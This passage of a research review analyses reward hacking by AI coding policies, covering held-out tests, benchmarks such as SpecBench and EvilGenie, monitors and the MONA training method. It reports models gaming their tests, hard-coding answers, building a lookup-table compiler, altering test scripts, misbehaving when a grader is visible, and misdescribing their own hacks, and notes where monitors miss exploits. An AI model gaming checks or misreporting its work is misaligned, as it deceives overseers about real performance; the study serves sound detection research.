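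Researchers can test whether a policy that learned to hack can still solve problems by closing the loophole and asking it for new answers, as Wong and colleagues did. If the policy solves about as many problems as the base model, it has kept the ability it started with. A low score is ambiguous, because the policy may have lost that ability or may still be attempting the hack it learned.

Experimenters can also change the instruction, either by telling the policy not to touch the test file or by presenting the problem as an ordinary request that doesn't mention tests. If the policy starts solving problems again, it had the ability all along, but continued failure doesn't show that the ability is gone, because the policy may be ignoring the instruction.

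The most informative experiment is to retrain the policy briefly with the loophole closed and see how quickly its score recovers. Suppose a model solved 40% of problems before training and 5% after learning to hack. Suppose also that twenty steps of this retraining bring it back to 38%, while the same training takes the base model from 40% to 42%. A 33-point gain in twenty steps is almost certainly too fast to be new learning, so most of the ability was still there. If the hacked policy reached only 8%, we could reasonably say it had lost the ability, at least for practical purposes.

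Brief retraining can't give a policy an ability that hacking kept it from learning, so an experimenter still needs a baseline policy trained without hacking to measure that loss.

In one variant of Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues told policies about the loophole during training and removed that text for the test. Hacking dropped from nearly 100% to almost none. These policies could stop hacking, but they had learned to hack under an explicit instruction, so the result may not apply to policies that learned the hack without one.

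#### General ability after learning to hack

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether *character training*, which teaches a model to follow a written set of principles, protects it against later training that rewards hacking. One of their principles was never to game an evaluation. They then trained the original model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, and the character-trained versions in coding environments that all contained loopholes.

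ImpossibleBench measures hacking by altering the tests of existing coding problems so that they contradict the task description. An honest solution fails these tests, so a pass indicates a hack. The original model's hacking rate on its LiveCodeBench version rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to hack, and mixing in further training on the principles didn't reduce their hacking.

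After the hacking training, accuracy dipped slightly on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, and performance suffered little on IFBench, a test of following instructions. Neither test contains the loopholes from training, so these scores are good evidence against broad damage to the model's general ability. They are much weaker evidence about programming, the skill that hacking had replaced during training, because a policy could become worse at writing code and still answer science questions as well as before.

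#### Low scores on problems that were always too hard

In the coding study by Hu and colleagues, the leaky pass rate rose in all four models while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. The low strict pass rate may reflect the difficulty of the problems rather than lost ability. The problems came from a filtered hard subset of a programming-competition dataset, with 1,461 for training and 163 held out. Control agents, which went through the reinforcement learning without first reading the documents about test-system tricks, rarely passed even the leaky scorer, so the researchers had to give them extra attempts to collect enough passing programs.

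The near-zero strict scores show that the reward came from hacks, but they can't show that hacking damaged the models. A model that could solve almost none of the problems without hacking had little ability to lose on them. Showing damage would require easier problems, on which the models scored well before training.

Hu and colleagues also varied the instruction, using five system prompts that ranged from asking for hacks to prohibiting them. The prohibitions delayed hacking and reduced it somewhat, but strict pass rates stayed near zero under all five prompts. Because each prompt was in place during training, these results don't show how a policy that had already learned to hack would respond to a new instruction. The researchers also gave multiple-choice questions to one policy that had learned to hack, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. It correctly identified its tricks as reward hacks, as it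 had before training, but it no longer acted on that knowledge and often described its own use of them as a way to prevent hacking.

#### Behaviour that depends on being graded

In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model hacked and cheated on many graded tasks. On alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the regular model, and it refused requests such as helping with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to misbehave on such requests by telling it in a prompt that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

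If hacking depends this strongly on context, a policy might also go back to solving problems properly when nobody appears to be grading it. That would suggest it had kept its ability rather than lost it. But the findings are about misconduct, not performance, and a policy that behaves well on ungraded requests could still have become worse at programming. Closing the loophole alone leaves the task obviously graded, so experimenters should also give the policy the same problems as ordinary requests and score the answers afterwards.

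### Models that hardly learn to hack

Some models make little use of loopholes even when researchers want them to. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed scorer, and a single secure scorer provides a comparison. EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on these problems. Across many variations of the reinforcement learning, the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward.

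Inability doesn't fully explain this, because models that find hacks about equally well can differ greatly in how readily they use them. EleutherAI next fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to hack, Qwen 3 32B and gpt-oss-20b each found about 35% of the new exploits. When not asked, gpt-oss-20b still used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%.

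This resistance to hacking doesn't seem to be a fixed property of a model family. Qwen3-8B also did not hack when Khalifa and colleagues trained it directly, but it hacked in over 96% of its final answers after fine-tuning on data with about 1.2% hacks. A training run without hacking is therefore evidence about that model with that training history, and a small change to the earlier data could produce a different result.

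Even the slow-growing gap in EleutherAI's run overstated the hacking. Many of the answers that passed only the flawed scorer, and not the secure one, were honest attempts with bugs that the flawed scorer's tests were too weak to catch.

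## Does failing held-out tests prove that a policy hacked?

Failing held-out tests is evidence that a policy hacked, and sometimes strong evidence, but it is not proof. Khalifa and colleagues warn against treating it as proof, and EleutherAI's run shows why, since some of its programs were honest attempts that contained bugs. The table lists the four main explanations for a program that passes the visible tests and fails a held-out one, and applies them to `second_largest`, the task of returning the second-largest distinct value in a list.

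| Explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate exploit | The program opens the test file and returns the answer listed there. |
| Code fitted to the visible cases | The program returns `sorted(numbers)[len(numbers) // 2]`, roughly the middle value, which happens to be right for all three visible lists. |
| Honest mistake | The program returns `sorted(numbers)[-2]`, which is wrong when the largest value occurs twice. |
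| Faulty held-out test | The program is correct, but the test expects 6 for `[6, 1, 6, 5]`, where the right answer is 5. |

All four would produce a failure on the list `[6, 1, 6, 5]`, so an evaluator who saw only the result couldn't tell them apart. Faulty tests are common enough that *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark for tests that coding agents write, measures whether the tests accept correct code as well as reject incorrect code.

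The middle-value program is the hardest to classify. A policy might write it after misreading the task or after trying formulas until the tests passed, and the finished program may look the same either way. In the second case, the policy fit its code to the visible tests instead of the task description, which is close to hard-coding even if the policy didn't plan to cheat.

### Overfitting and reward hacking

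People often describe hard-coding as overfitting to the tests, and some use "overfitting" and "reward hacking" as synonyms. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *MONA*, a paper about a training method meant to prevent some kinds of hacking. They use "overfitting" to mean a failure to generalise to the environment where the model will be used, and attribute reward hacking to a failure to specify the reward. They add that hacking can happen even when generalisation is perfect.

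Gabor and colleagues retell the example of GenProg, an early program that repaired code by trial and error. Its task was to sort a list, and it produced code that returned an empty list, because the checker tested only whether the output was in order. An empty list is always in order, so this code would pass the same checker on any new list, which means it hasn't overfitted. Held-out tests would catch the hack only if they also checked that the output contained the original items.

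Hard-coding is confusing because a program can generalise badly while the policy that wrote it generalises very well. The hard-coded program works on three lists and fails on the rest, but the policy may be able to hard-code answers to any new problem. Held-out tests detect the program's failure to generalise but not its cause, which is a reward that depends only on inputs the policy can read.

A policy can also overfit without hacking. For example, it might memorise correct solutions to its training problems and so earn its reward with working code.

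### Early evidence from program repair

Software engineers ran into this problem before language models could write useful code. An automated repair tool takes a program with a bug and a set of tests, and tries edits until every test passes. Most earlier test-based evaluations judged the repair by the same tests the tool had used. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) used two independent sets of tests for each program, one to guide the repair and one to evaluate it. A repair that passes the first set but fails the second is called an *overfitting patch*, a term that *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) traces to this study.

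Smith and colleagues collected 998 buggy programs that students submitted for six assignments in an introductory C course. The instructor wrote one set of tests from the assignment descriptions, and the researchers produced a second, held-out set from a correct solution, mostly with an automatic test generator. They ran two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, on the programs using the instructor's tests, and scored the successful repairs on the held-out tests. The median repair from each tool passed every test the tool had used, but only 75% of the held-out tests. If a program already passed most of its tests, a repair was more likely to break something than to fix the program.

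One assignment was to return the median of three numbers. In this example the test sets swapped roles, so GenProg worked from the six generated tests, and the instructor's seven tests were held out. A student's program failed one of the generated tests, on the numbers 2, 0 and 1. GenProg's repair added a rule that returned the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. This gives the right answer for 2, 0 and 1, and it doesn't affect the other five tests because none of them has a second number smaller than the first. But the instructor's tests included 6, 2 and 8, for which the repaired program returned 8 instead of 6. The repaired program passed all six generated tests but only five of the seven held-out ones, one fewer than the student's original.

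GenProg copies and deletes pieces of existing code, more or less at random, and keeps the versions that pass more tests. Selecting on the visible cases was enough to produce code fitted to them, even though GenProg has no representation of the assignment or of cheating.

Smith and colleagues also scored the students' own final versions. The students had never seen the instructor's tests and knew only how many they passed. Their programs often failed held-out tests too, and the difference between students and tools was not statistically significant. These were beginners writing programs of about 20 lines, so we can infer little about modern coding agents from the rate. But the result shows that people who can't read the tests, and so can't hard-code them, may still produce the pattern that evaluators take for hacking.

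Repairs also passed more held-out tests when guided by a larger share of the instructor's tests. Repairs guided by the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than repairs guided by the instructor's tests did on the generated ones. The same tool therefore had a small or large gap between visible and held-out scores depending on which tests guided it, so such a gap partly measures the quality of the visible tests.

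Language models show a similar pattern. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) let models revise their fixes for real software issues against generated tests. In one experiment, 14 of 22 revised fixes failed the hidden tests. When the model could not see the generated tests and was told only whether it had passed them, fewer fixes agreed with those tests, but the number that passed the hidden tests also fell slightly.

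### SpecBench

In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues applied the two-suite method to much larger programs. The 30 tasks in their benchmark, *SpecBench*, average 59 visible tests of single features and 93 held-out tests, most of which combine features. They call the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate the *reward hacking gap*.

The gap grew with the size of the task, which Zhao and colleagues measured by the number of lines in their reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. In the abstract, they write that the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. In the body, they give the figure as 27 points and apply it to the 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeds, so it describes the worst runs rather than typical ones. The fit is also loose, with an R-squared of 0.21, where 1 would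 mean that code size predicted the gap perfectly.

Zhao and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps between visible and held-out scores. Visible scores were nearly identical across models, so the difference came from the held-out tests.

Zhao and colleagues interpret any gap above zero as gaming of the visible tests. They argue that the held-out tests add no requirements, so a program that follows the specification would pass both sets. The premise is sound, but it shows only that a program with a gap doesn't fully follow the specification, and bugs could cause that too. A weaker model would probably make more mistakes when combining features, which would produce larger gaps even if no model tried to game the tests.

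Zhao and colleagues inspected a sample of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures came from unhandled edge cases or from what they call *feature isolation*, where each feature works alone but not with the others. One agent, which they say was not deliberately hacking, built a database that passed 100% of the visible tests but 35% of the held-out ones. The database could join two tables and group rows, but its grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had brought in.

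One run did produce a blatant exploit. The task was to write a C compiler, and the coding agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program and returned the stored result, scoring 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones, but the search procedure kept the lookup table because its visible score was higher. If any positive gap counted as hacking, the genuine compiler's 10-point gap would make it a hack too.

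#### Where the rule goes wrong

Zhao and colleagues also evaluated a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. Its developers used a different set of tests and never optimised it for *SpecBench*. It scored 97.8% on SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of the gap came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The gap is better described as a missing feature than as reward hacking, because the visible tests played no part in the compiler's development and so can't have been gamed. Zhao and colleagues take it as a sign that reward hacking extends to human-guided development. They are right about the developers' own test suite, which contained only valid programs and so gave the developers no reason to work on error detection.

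An earlier version of the same research, on GPU kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips), has this problem more severely. The researchers counted an optimisation as a hack if it made the kernel faster in isolation without making a full training run faster. By this rule, 73.8% of the optimisations were hacks. Some surely were, but an honest improvement to a step that takes 1% of the running time could easily fail to speed up the whole run.

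A more useful experiment added tests of combined features to the visible set. If an agent could have combined the features but had no reason to, the gap should shrink. On one database task it fell from 35 points to 9, although that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about 9 points. On several other tasks the gap barely changed, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the combinations. On the C compiler it grew by 25 points. Inability therefore probably explains a good part of the gap on some tasks, while on others the agents did only what the visible tests rewarded.

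#### Measuring hacking without inferring it from scores

Harder tasks can widen the gap in two ways, by causing more honest failures and by causing more hacks. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text games and automatically recorded when a model used one. For example, they hid a file with the solution to a word puzzle and recorded a hack whenever a model tried to read it. In most models and games, hacking became more common as the game became harder.

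Because Roth and colleagues detect hacks directly, they can report how often a model hacks separately from how often it wins without hacking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hacked in 9.5% of its runs and Gemma 4 31B in 9.0%, but Claude won 58.3% of the games in which it didn't hack and Gemma only 39.6%. These win rates aren't perfectly comparable, because if a model hacks mainly when it is losing, the games left in its hack-free group are easier. Still, the two models hacked about equally often despite very different ability, and someone who saw only the gap in their scores could have concluded that Gemma hacked more. This approach detects only the hacks researchers have planted, however.

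### How EvilGenie compared held-out tests with human review

*EvilGenie* (Gabor et al., November 2025, revised May 2026) gave 154 hard programming problems to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To check what held-out failures meant, a human reviewer read the solutions flagged by the held-out tests, a judge model or the check for edited test files.

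Nine of the problems were *ambiguous*, meaning the tests contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several valid answers. On some of these, an honest solution had almost no chance of passing. The table shows what the reviewer found among the 14 solutions that passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test.

| Human classification | 145 unambiguous problems | 9 ambiguous problems |
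|---|---|---|
| Reward hack | 2 | 5 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 0 |
| Honest attempt | 4 | 0 |

A heuristic here is a solution that works on many inputs without solving the general problem. For example, it might search properly on small inputs but return a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues classify heuristics as misaligned behaviour but not as clear hacking. Three of the four honest attempts were too slow, and the other missed an edge case.

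Only two of the nine held-out failures on the unambiguous problems were hacks, or five if heuristics count, compared with all five on the ambiguous problems. The held-out tests worked the same way for both groups, and the main difference was how many hacks there were to find. The numbers are small, but Gabor and colleagues' tables imply that about 3 of 276 solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks on the unambiguous problems, compared with 8 of 13 on the ambiguous ones.

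Passing the held-out tests didn't rule out a hack either. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every test because the original test cases covered the problem poorly. Gemini once submitted a correct program but also altered the testing script, which counted as a hack. Some of Claude Code's hard-coded solutions failed even the visible tests, so an evaluator who examined only passing solutions would have missed them.

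The judge models made few mistakes on the unambiguous problems. GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hacks, so held-out tests added little. When Gabor and colleagues extended the benchmark to more models, they relied on a single judge and stopped using held-out tests to look for hacks.

These results may overstate how well the judges would do elsewhere, for two reasons. The reviewer didn't read most of the unflagged solutions, so a hack that every method missed would probably have counted as honest. Contest problems also have short solutions, and Gabor and colleagues note that judges have done worse on larger codebases, the kind *SpecBench* tests.

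### Why the same failure can mean different things

Zhao and colleagues treat a held-out failure as hacking, while Gabor and colleagues found that many such failures came from honest attempts. Much of the disagreement is due to the *base rate*, the share of all solutions that are hacks, whatever their held-out results.

The table compares two invented groups of 1,000 solutions that pass the visible tests, one with 50 hacks and the other with 800. In both groups, hacks fail the held-out tests 90% of the time and honest solutions fail them 8% of the time.

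| | 50 hacks, 950 honest | 800 hacks, 200 honest |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks that fail | 45 | 720 |
| Honest solutions that fail | 76 | 16 |
| All failures | 121 | 736 |
| Share of failures that are hacks | 37% | 98% |
| Share of passes that are hacks | 0.6% | 30% |

The tests are equally accurate in both columns. With 50 hacks, most failures come from honest solutions. Nearly all the hacks fail and only a small fraction of the 950 honest solutions do, but that fraction is still the larger number. With 800 hacks, an evaluator who called every failure a hack would be right 98% of the time. Hacks and honest solutions account for equal numbers of failures when hacks make up about 8% of the solutions.

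The last row shows that in the group with 800 hacks, 30% of the solutions that *pass* the held-out tests are also hacks. Passing is therefore very reassuring when hacking is rare, but much less so when it is common.

The same arithmetic explains why held-out tests add so little to a good judge. Across all *EvilGenie* problems, the GPT-5 judge flagged about 1% of the honest solutions and missed 16.7% of the hacks. At those rates, it would correctly flag about 42 solutions in the group with 50 hacks and wrongly flag about 10, so 81% of the flagged solutions would be hacks, compared with 37% for held-out tests. In the group with 800 hacks, the two methods would be nearly equal, at over 99% for the judge and 98% for held-out tests.

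Both research groups tested finished agents, not policies they had trained on the loophole. An agent in *SpecBench* can revise its program many times to raise the visible score, and a search procedure picks among the versions, but the underlying model doesn't change. So neither benchmark gives the base rate for a policy that learned to hack during reinforcement learning, and that rate can be far higher. In the study by Wong, Engels and Nanda, about 79% of the unmitigated policies' answers were outright hacks. If a policy hacks that often, almost every solution that passes the visible tests and fails a sound held-out evaluation will be a hack.

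### Judging a whole policy

An evaluator who only wants to know how well a policy performs doesn't need to explain the failures. If the held-out tests are sound, a program that fails them doesn't do the task, whether the cause was a hack or a bug.

Explaining the gap takes more information. In the invented example, if *h* is the share of solutions that are hacks and *f* is the share that fail, then:

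```
f = 0.90h + 0.08(1 - h)
h = (f - 0.08) / 0.82
```

A failure rate of 12.1% gives *h* = 5%, and 73.6% gives 80%, both correct for their groups. But the calculation depends heavily on the assumption that honest solutions fail 8% of the time. Suppose a weaker model never hacks, but its honest solutions fail 25% of the time. An evaluator who still assumed 8% would conclude that 21% of its solutions were hacks. A comparison between strong and weak models, like the one in *SpecBench*, can be wrong for this reason.

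The clean baseline shows roughly how often honest solutions from the same model fail the held-out tests. If 8% of the baseline's passing solutions fail them and 74% of the unmitigated run's do, ordinary bugs are very unlikely to explain the difference. The estimate is approximate because a policy that hacks the hard problems will attempt only the easier ones honestly, so its honest solutions may fail less often than the baseline's.

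A report of hacking also needs more than held-out results. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, a defensible report states whether the model could inspect the tests or the scoring code, how the researchers decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

### Judging a single answer

If a program fails a held-out test, that is a reason to read its code. In the invented example, a failure multiplies the odds of a hack by 0.90/0.08, or about 11. That is a large increase, but not enough to conclude that the program hacked if hacking was very unlikely to begin with. The number of failed tests also helps distinguish hacks from honest mistakes. Each of the four honest attempts in *EvilGenie* failed only one held-out test, whereas a fully hard-coded program would probably fail nearly all of them. However, a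 policy that hard-codes only a few difficult cases could still look like an honest one with a bug.

A monitor can read what the agent did as well as the result, but it has to be capable enough to tell exploits from honest failures. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task in which an agent could game its completion score, and compared exploits with honest failures that left the same gap in the score. Monitors were compared by AUC, the probability that a monitor ranks a random exploit above a random honest failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The main small monitor reached 0.64. A more capable one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reached 0.80 and wrongly flagged 1 of 35 honest failures. The data included only 14 exploits, so the 95% interval for Gemini's AUC was wide, from 0.66 to 0.93.

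Gemini did much worse on an exploit that no prompt had named. It usually described the agent's action correctly, yet in 30 new episodes it never flagged the action as an exploit. A program with two fixed rules caught every exploit that Kezendirane knew about, but someone had to know about an exploit before writing a rule for it.

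## Can removing the incentive for multi-step hacks raise real performance?

Removing the incentive can raise real performance, at least when the policy helps produce its own scoring. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write easy tests. When trained with MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) instead, the model earned less reward, but its code did better on held-out tests.

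A penalty on hacked answers works only if someone can detect the hack. MONA doesn't need detection, because it changes which rewards count towards which actions.

### How MONA differs from ordinary reinforcement learning

A *step* is one action by the policy, followed by a reward or some response it can react to. In a *single-step hack*, one bad action earns high reward, as when a policy submits a hard-coded program. A *multi-step hack* needs at least two actions that earn extra reward only in combination. For example, a policy can write easy tests and then submit a useless program that passes them. The easy tests alone would earn nothing extra, and the useless program would normally fail.

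Here are the two objectives for the action at step *i*, where *r* is the reward at a step, *T* is the last step and E is the expected value. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

```
Ordinary RL:  maximise  r_i + E[ γ r_(i+1) + γ² r_(i+2) + ... + γ^(T-i) r_T ]
MONA:         maximise  r_i + A_i
```

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, so it can reinforce an action whose only benefit is to make a later reward easier to get. MONA is "myopic" because it leaves out the later rewards. It replaces them with the *approval*, *A*, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model or a hand-written rule, but must judge the action without observing its consequences.

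A policy trained this way can still carry out long plans, as long as each step looks useful to the overseer when the policy takes it. The change to the training code is small. Farquhar and colleagues split each multi-step attempt into separate one-step attempts, add the overseer's approval to each reward, and run the usual update.

### A worked example with two steps

Suppose a policy has to write tests for `second_largest` and then write the function. Half the time it writes easy tests, which check ten times that `[3, 1, 2]` gives 2. Otherwise it writes thorough tests, with negative numbers and repeated values. A rater checks only whether the tests are correct, so both sets earn a reward of 1.

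After easy tests, the policy submits a program that always returns 2. The program passes and earns a reward of 1, although it would fail any sound held-out evaluation. After thorough tests, the policy solves the problem in 40% of its attempts, so it earns 0.4 on average. The advantages below are the reward minus the average for the two kinds of test, with no discount.

| | Easy tests | Thorough tests |
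|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average reward for the code | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Advantage of writing these tests, ordinary RL | +0.3 | -0.3 |
| Advantage of writing these tests, MONA | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary training reinforces easy tests because the reward for the code counts towards them. MONA favors neither easy nor harder tests, so it doesn't change how common easy tests are.

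Filan (2025) raised this problem in an interview with MONA researcher David Lindner on the AI safety podcast AXRP, asking why a myopically trained policy wouldn't write the easy tests, which are also shorter, if both kinds earn the same reward. Lindner answered that the model wasn't inclined to write trivial tests to begin with, and that the rater, though told to judge correctness, probably also favoured more comprehensive tests. He thought the rater's bias was the main reason, but the team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

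Under MONA, a slight bias against the easy tests is enough for training to gradually remove them. If the rater gives them 0.9 instead of 1, their advantage becomes -0.05 and that of the thorough tests becomes +0.05. Under ordinary training, the totals are 1.9 for the easy tests and 1.4 for the thorough ones, so the easy tests still have an advantage of +0.25. The rater would have to mark them down by more than 0.6 to reverse this.

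To see the effect on real performance, suppose that practice under MONA raises the policy's success rate after thorough tests from 40% to 80%.

| | Share of easy tests | Pass rate on its own tests | Real performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| Ordinary RL | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| MONA, rater indifferent | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| MONA, rater slightly prefers thorough tests | 0% | 80% | 80% |

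The best of the three trained policies has the lowest pass rate on its own tests. Half of MONA's final performance comes from the rater's slight preference, so myopia does not explain the whole gain in this example.

### The test-driven development experiment

Farquhar and colleagues meant their experiment to represent cases where developers can't fully check the work and so rely on the model for part of the evaluation. The policy, Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a problem and wrote ten tests. It then received the problem again, along with its tests, and wrote the code.

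A second, fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the tests. Each test scored 1 if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 if neither did. The rating was the average score, minus a small penalty for writing more or fewer than ten tests. The rater's instructions did not reward coverage, so ten copies of one correct test could get full marks.

The coding reward was the fraction of the policy's own tests that its code passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code. The test-writing reward counted a tenth as much as the coding reward. Under ordinary training, then, even a very poor rating for the tests would reduce the policy's total reward by much less than it could gain by making the code easy to write.

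#### Problems and held-out tests

The problems came from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a set of short programming exercises. Many of the originals were ambiguous or had incorrect tests, so the researchers used a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to rewrite them, write new tests and solutions, and create more problems.

To filter out ambiguous problems, they generated 20 solutions to each problem and grouped together solutions that passed and failed the same tests. They kept a problem only if the largest group had at least 10 more solutions than the next largest. This left 1,149 problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation.

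Each problem had ten to twenty ground-truth tests, which were held out and did not affect the policy's reward. They are probably much better than the policy's own tests, but a model also generated them. The filter removes problems on which Gemini 1.5 Pro's solutions disagree, so it would miss an error that nearly all the solutions share.

#### Results

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten policies the ordinary way and ten with MONA, using different seeds and the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted as reward for writing the tests. The ordinarily trained policies earned a high measured reward but scored low on the held-out tests, where the MONA policies did much better despite earning less measured reward.

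The paper plots these scores for every seed over about 1,500 training steps, but doesn't state the final values. It also has no baseline policy rewarded on the ground-truth tests. The experiment therefore shows which method did better, but not how much of the hacking damage MONA prevented.

Examples of the policies' work show how the two methods came to produce different results. At the start, both policies wrote tests that were reasonable but narrow, and code with obvious mistakes, such as returning the larger of two numbers when the problem asked for the smaller. After 300 to 400 steps, both wrote better code.

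By then, the two policies' tests already differed. One problem was to capitalise the first and last letter of every word in a string. Apart from an empty string, the ordinary policy tested only single words, while the MONA policy also tested sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the ordinary policy's narrower tests may have been an early sign of hacking, before it was clear from the training curves.

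After about 500 steps, the ordinary policy was hacking heavily. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]`, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA policy wrote `sorted(A)`. Later in training, the ordinary policy settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

Policies trained with both methods tried the multi-step hack during training, so the MONA policy didn't fail to learn it merely because it never encountered it. With MONA, the policy sometimes wrote easy tests and then trivial code, but the reward for the code didn't reinforce writing the easy tests.

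### How much of the gain was new ability

The gain is hard to interpret because Farquhar and colleagues lowered the policy's initial score. Gemini 1.5 Flash could already solve problems like these, so to leave room for improvement, they told it in the prompt that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution. They acknowledge that the prompt probably affected learning in subtle ways.

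They report that without the prompt, ordinary training still taught the hack and MONA still avoided it, but the MONA policy didn't learn anything new. Some or all of the improvement in the main experiment may therefore have come from learning to ignore the prompt rather than learning to program. Either way, the policy trained with MONA was more useful than the one trained without it. For a model that already programs well, MONA's benefit would be to keep training from doing harm.

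The ordinary policy may also have kept some of its programming ability. Its held-out score covers programs it wrote to pass its own easy tests. An experimenter could check whether it can still write correct code by replacing its test-writing step with thorough tests written by someone else.

#### Single-step hacks remain

MONA doesn't remove the incentive to hard-code answers, because that hack happens entirely within the coding step. Lindner said in Filan's interview that hard-coding sometimes happened in the experiments, more often with ordinary training than with MONA, and that the length penalty was there to prevent it.

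A penalty of 0.002 per character would reduce the reward by roughly 0.76 for ten lines like those in the hard-coded `second_largest` program, compared with about 0.07 for the one-line honest solution. But the penalty suits only short problems, because a correct program of 500 characters would lose 1 point, as much as it could earn by passing every test.

The length penalty also rewards the other hack. Returning a list unchanged takes eight fewer characters than sorting it, so once the two programs score the same on the tests, the wrong one gets 0.016 more reward. Farquhar and colleagues think this made the ordinary policy's behaviour especially strong.

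The replaced test functions in *Steering RL Training* and the altered checkers in Countdown-Code were single-step hacks too. MONA would not have prevented them, because there was no later reward to cut off. It would also have had no effect in the test-driven experiment if the policy had written its tests and code in one step.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that removing only multi-step hacks is still progress, because a policy has fewer ways to mislead the overseer in a single step and can't first move into a situation that the overseer doesn't understand. This is plausible, but it requires the developer to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately.

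### Why the gain depends on the reward

MONA can beat ordinary training on real performance only because the reward doesn't measure exactly what the designer wanted. If it did, ordinary training would maximise real performance by maximising the total reward. MONA would only lose information by ignoring later rewards, and could at best match ordinary training.

The two-step example can show how wrong it has to be. Suppose the developer has some sound hidden tests and lets them supply a share *q* of the coding reward, with the policy's own tests supplying the rest. After easy tests, the constant program passes the policy's tests and fails the hidden ones, so it earns 1 - *q*. After thorough tests, the policy solves the problem 40% of the time and earns an average of 0.4 whichever tests count. Ordinary training therefore reinforces easy tests when

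```
1 - q > 0.4
    q < 0.6
```

Ordinary training would favour thorough tests only if hidden tests supplied more than 60% of the reward. For a policy that could solve the problem 80% of the time, a 20% share would be enough, because it would have less to gain from hacking.

If hidden tests supplied the whole coding reward, the comparison would reverse. Easy tests would lead to a total of 1.0 and thorough tests to 1.4, so ordinary training would give thorough tests an advantage of +0.2. MONA with an indifferent rater would still give them 0. Only ordinary training would then teach the policy to write better tests from the results of the code.

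All three settings that Farquhar and colleagues tested had misspecified rewards, so they can't show how much MONA would reduce performance when the reward is sound. Lindner told Filan that the team had looked at situations where MONA helps. He also said that their coding set-up isn't how anyone would really try to build a better coding agent, and that more realistic experiments were the follow-up he most wanted.

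#### The expected cost

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance in some cases, because the policy won't learn excellent strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Their example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which baffled experts but later proved brilliant. Ordinary training could find the move because the rules of Go define winning exactly, but a human overseer would probably not have approved it.

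Filan thought this a poor example, since Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He preferred some opening moves that Go programs discovered, because people understood them only after playing about ten moves further. He proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to see how far it could surpass the amateur. That would be a good test of how much performance is lost by training on approval, because the outcome of a game measures real performance exactly.

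In theory, how much performance MONA loses depends on the approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after it, a perfectly trained MONA policy earns at least as much as the expert. If the expert is optimal, the policy is also optimal. But both results concern the reward as written, so if that reward is flawed, an "optimal" expert would be one that hacks it.

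MONA's developers don't recommend it for current systems. For those, they would first increase monitoring and fix the hacks it finds. They developed MONA for future systems whose hacks people may be unable to detect.

A developer who did use MONA could easily conclude that it had failed, since it usually gives a lower training reward. In a post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues note that a high-quality held-out evaluation might reveal MONA's advantage. But if sound tests were fast and inexpensive enough to use throughout training, the developer could reward the policy on them and wouldn't need MONA. MONA therefore fits most naturally where good evaluation exists but is too slow or expensive to apply to every answer.

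### When the approval lets the hack back in

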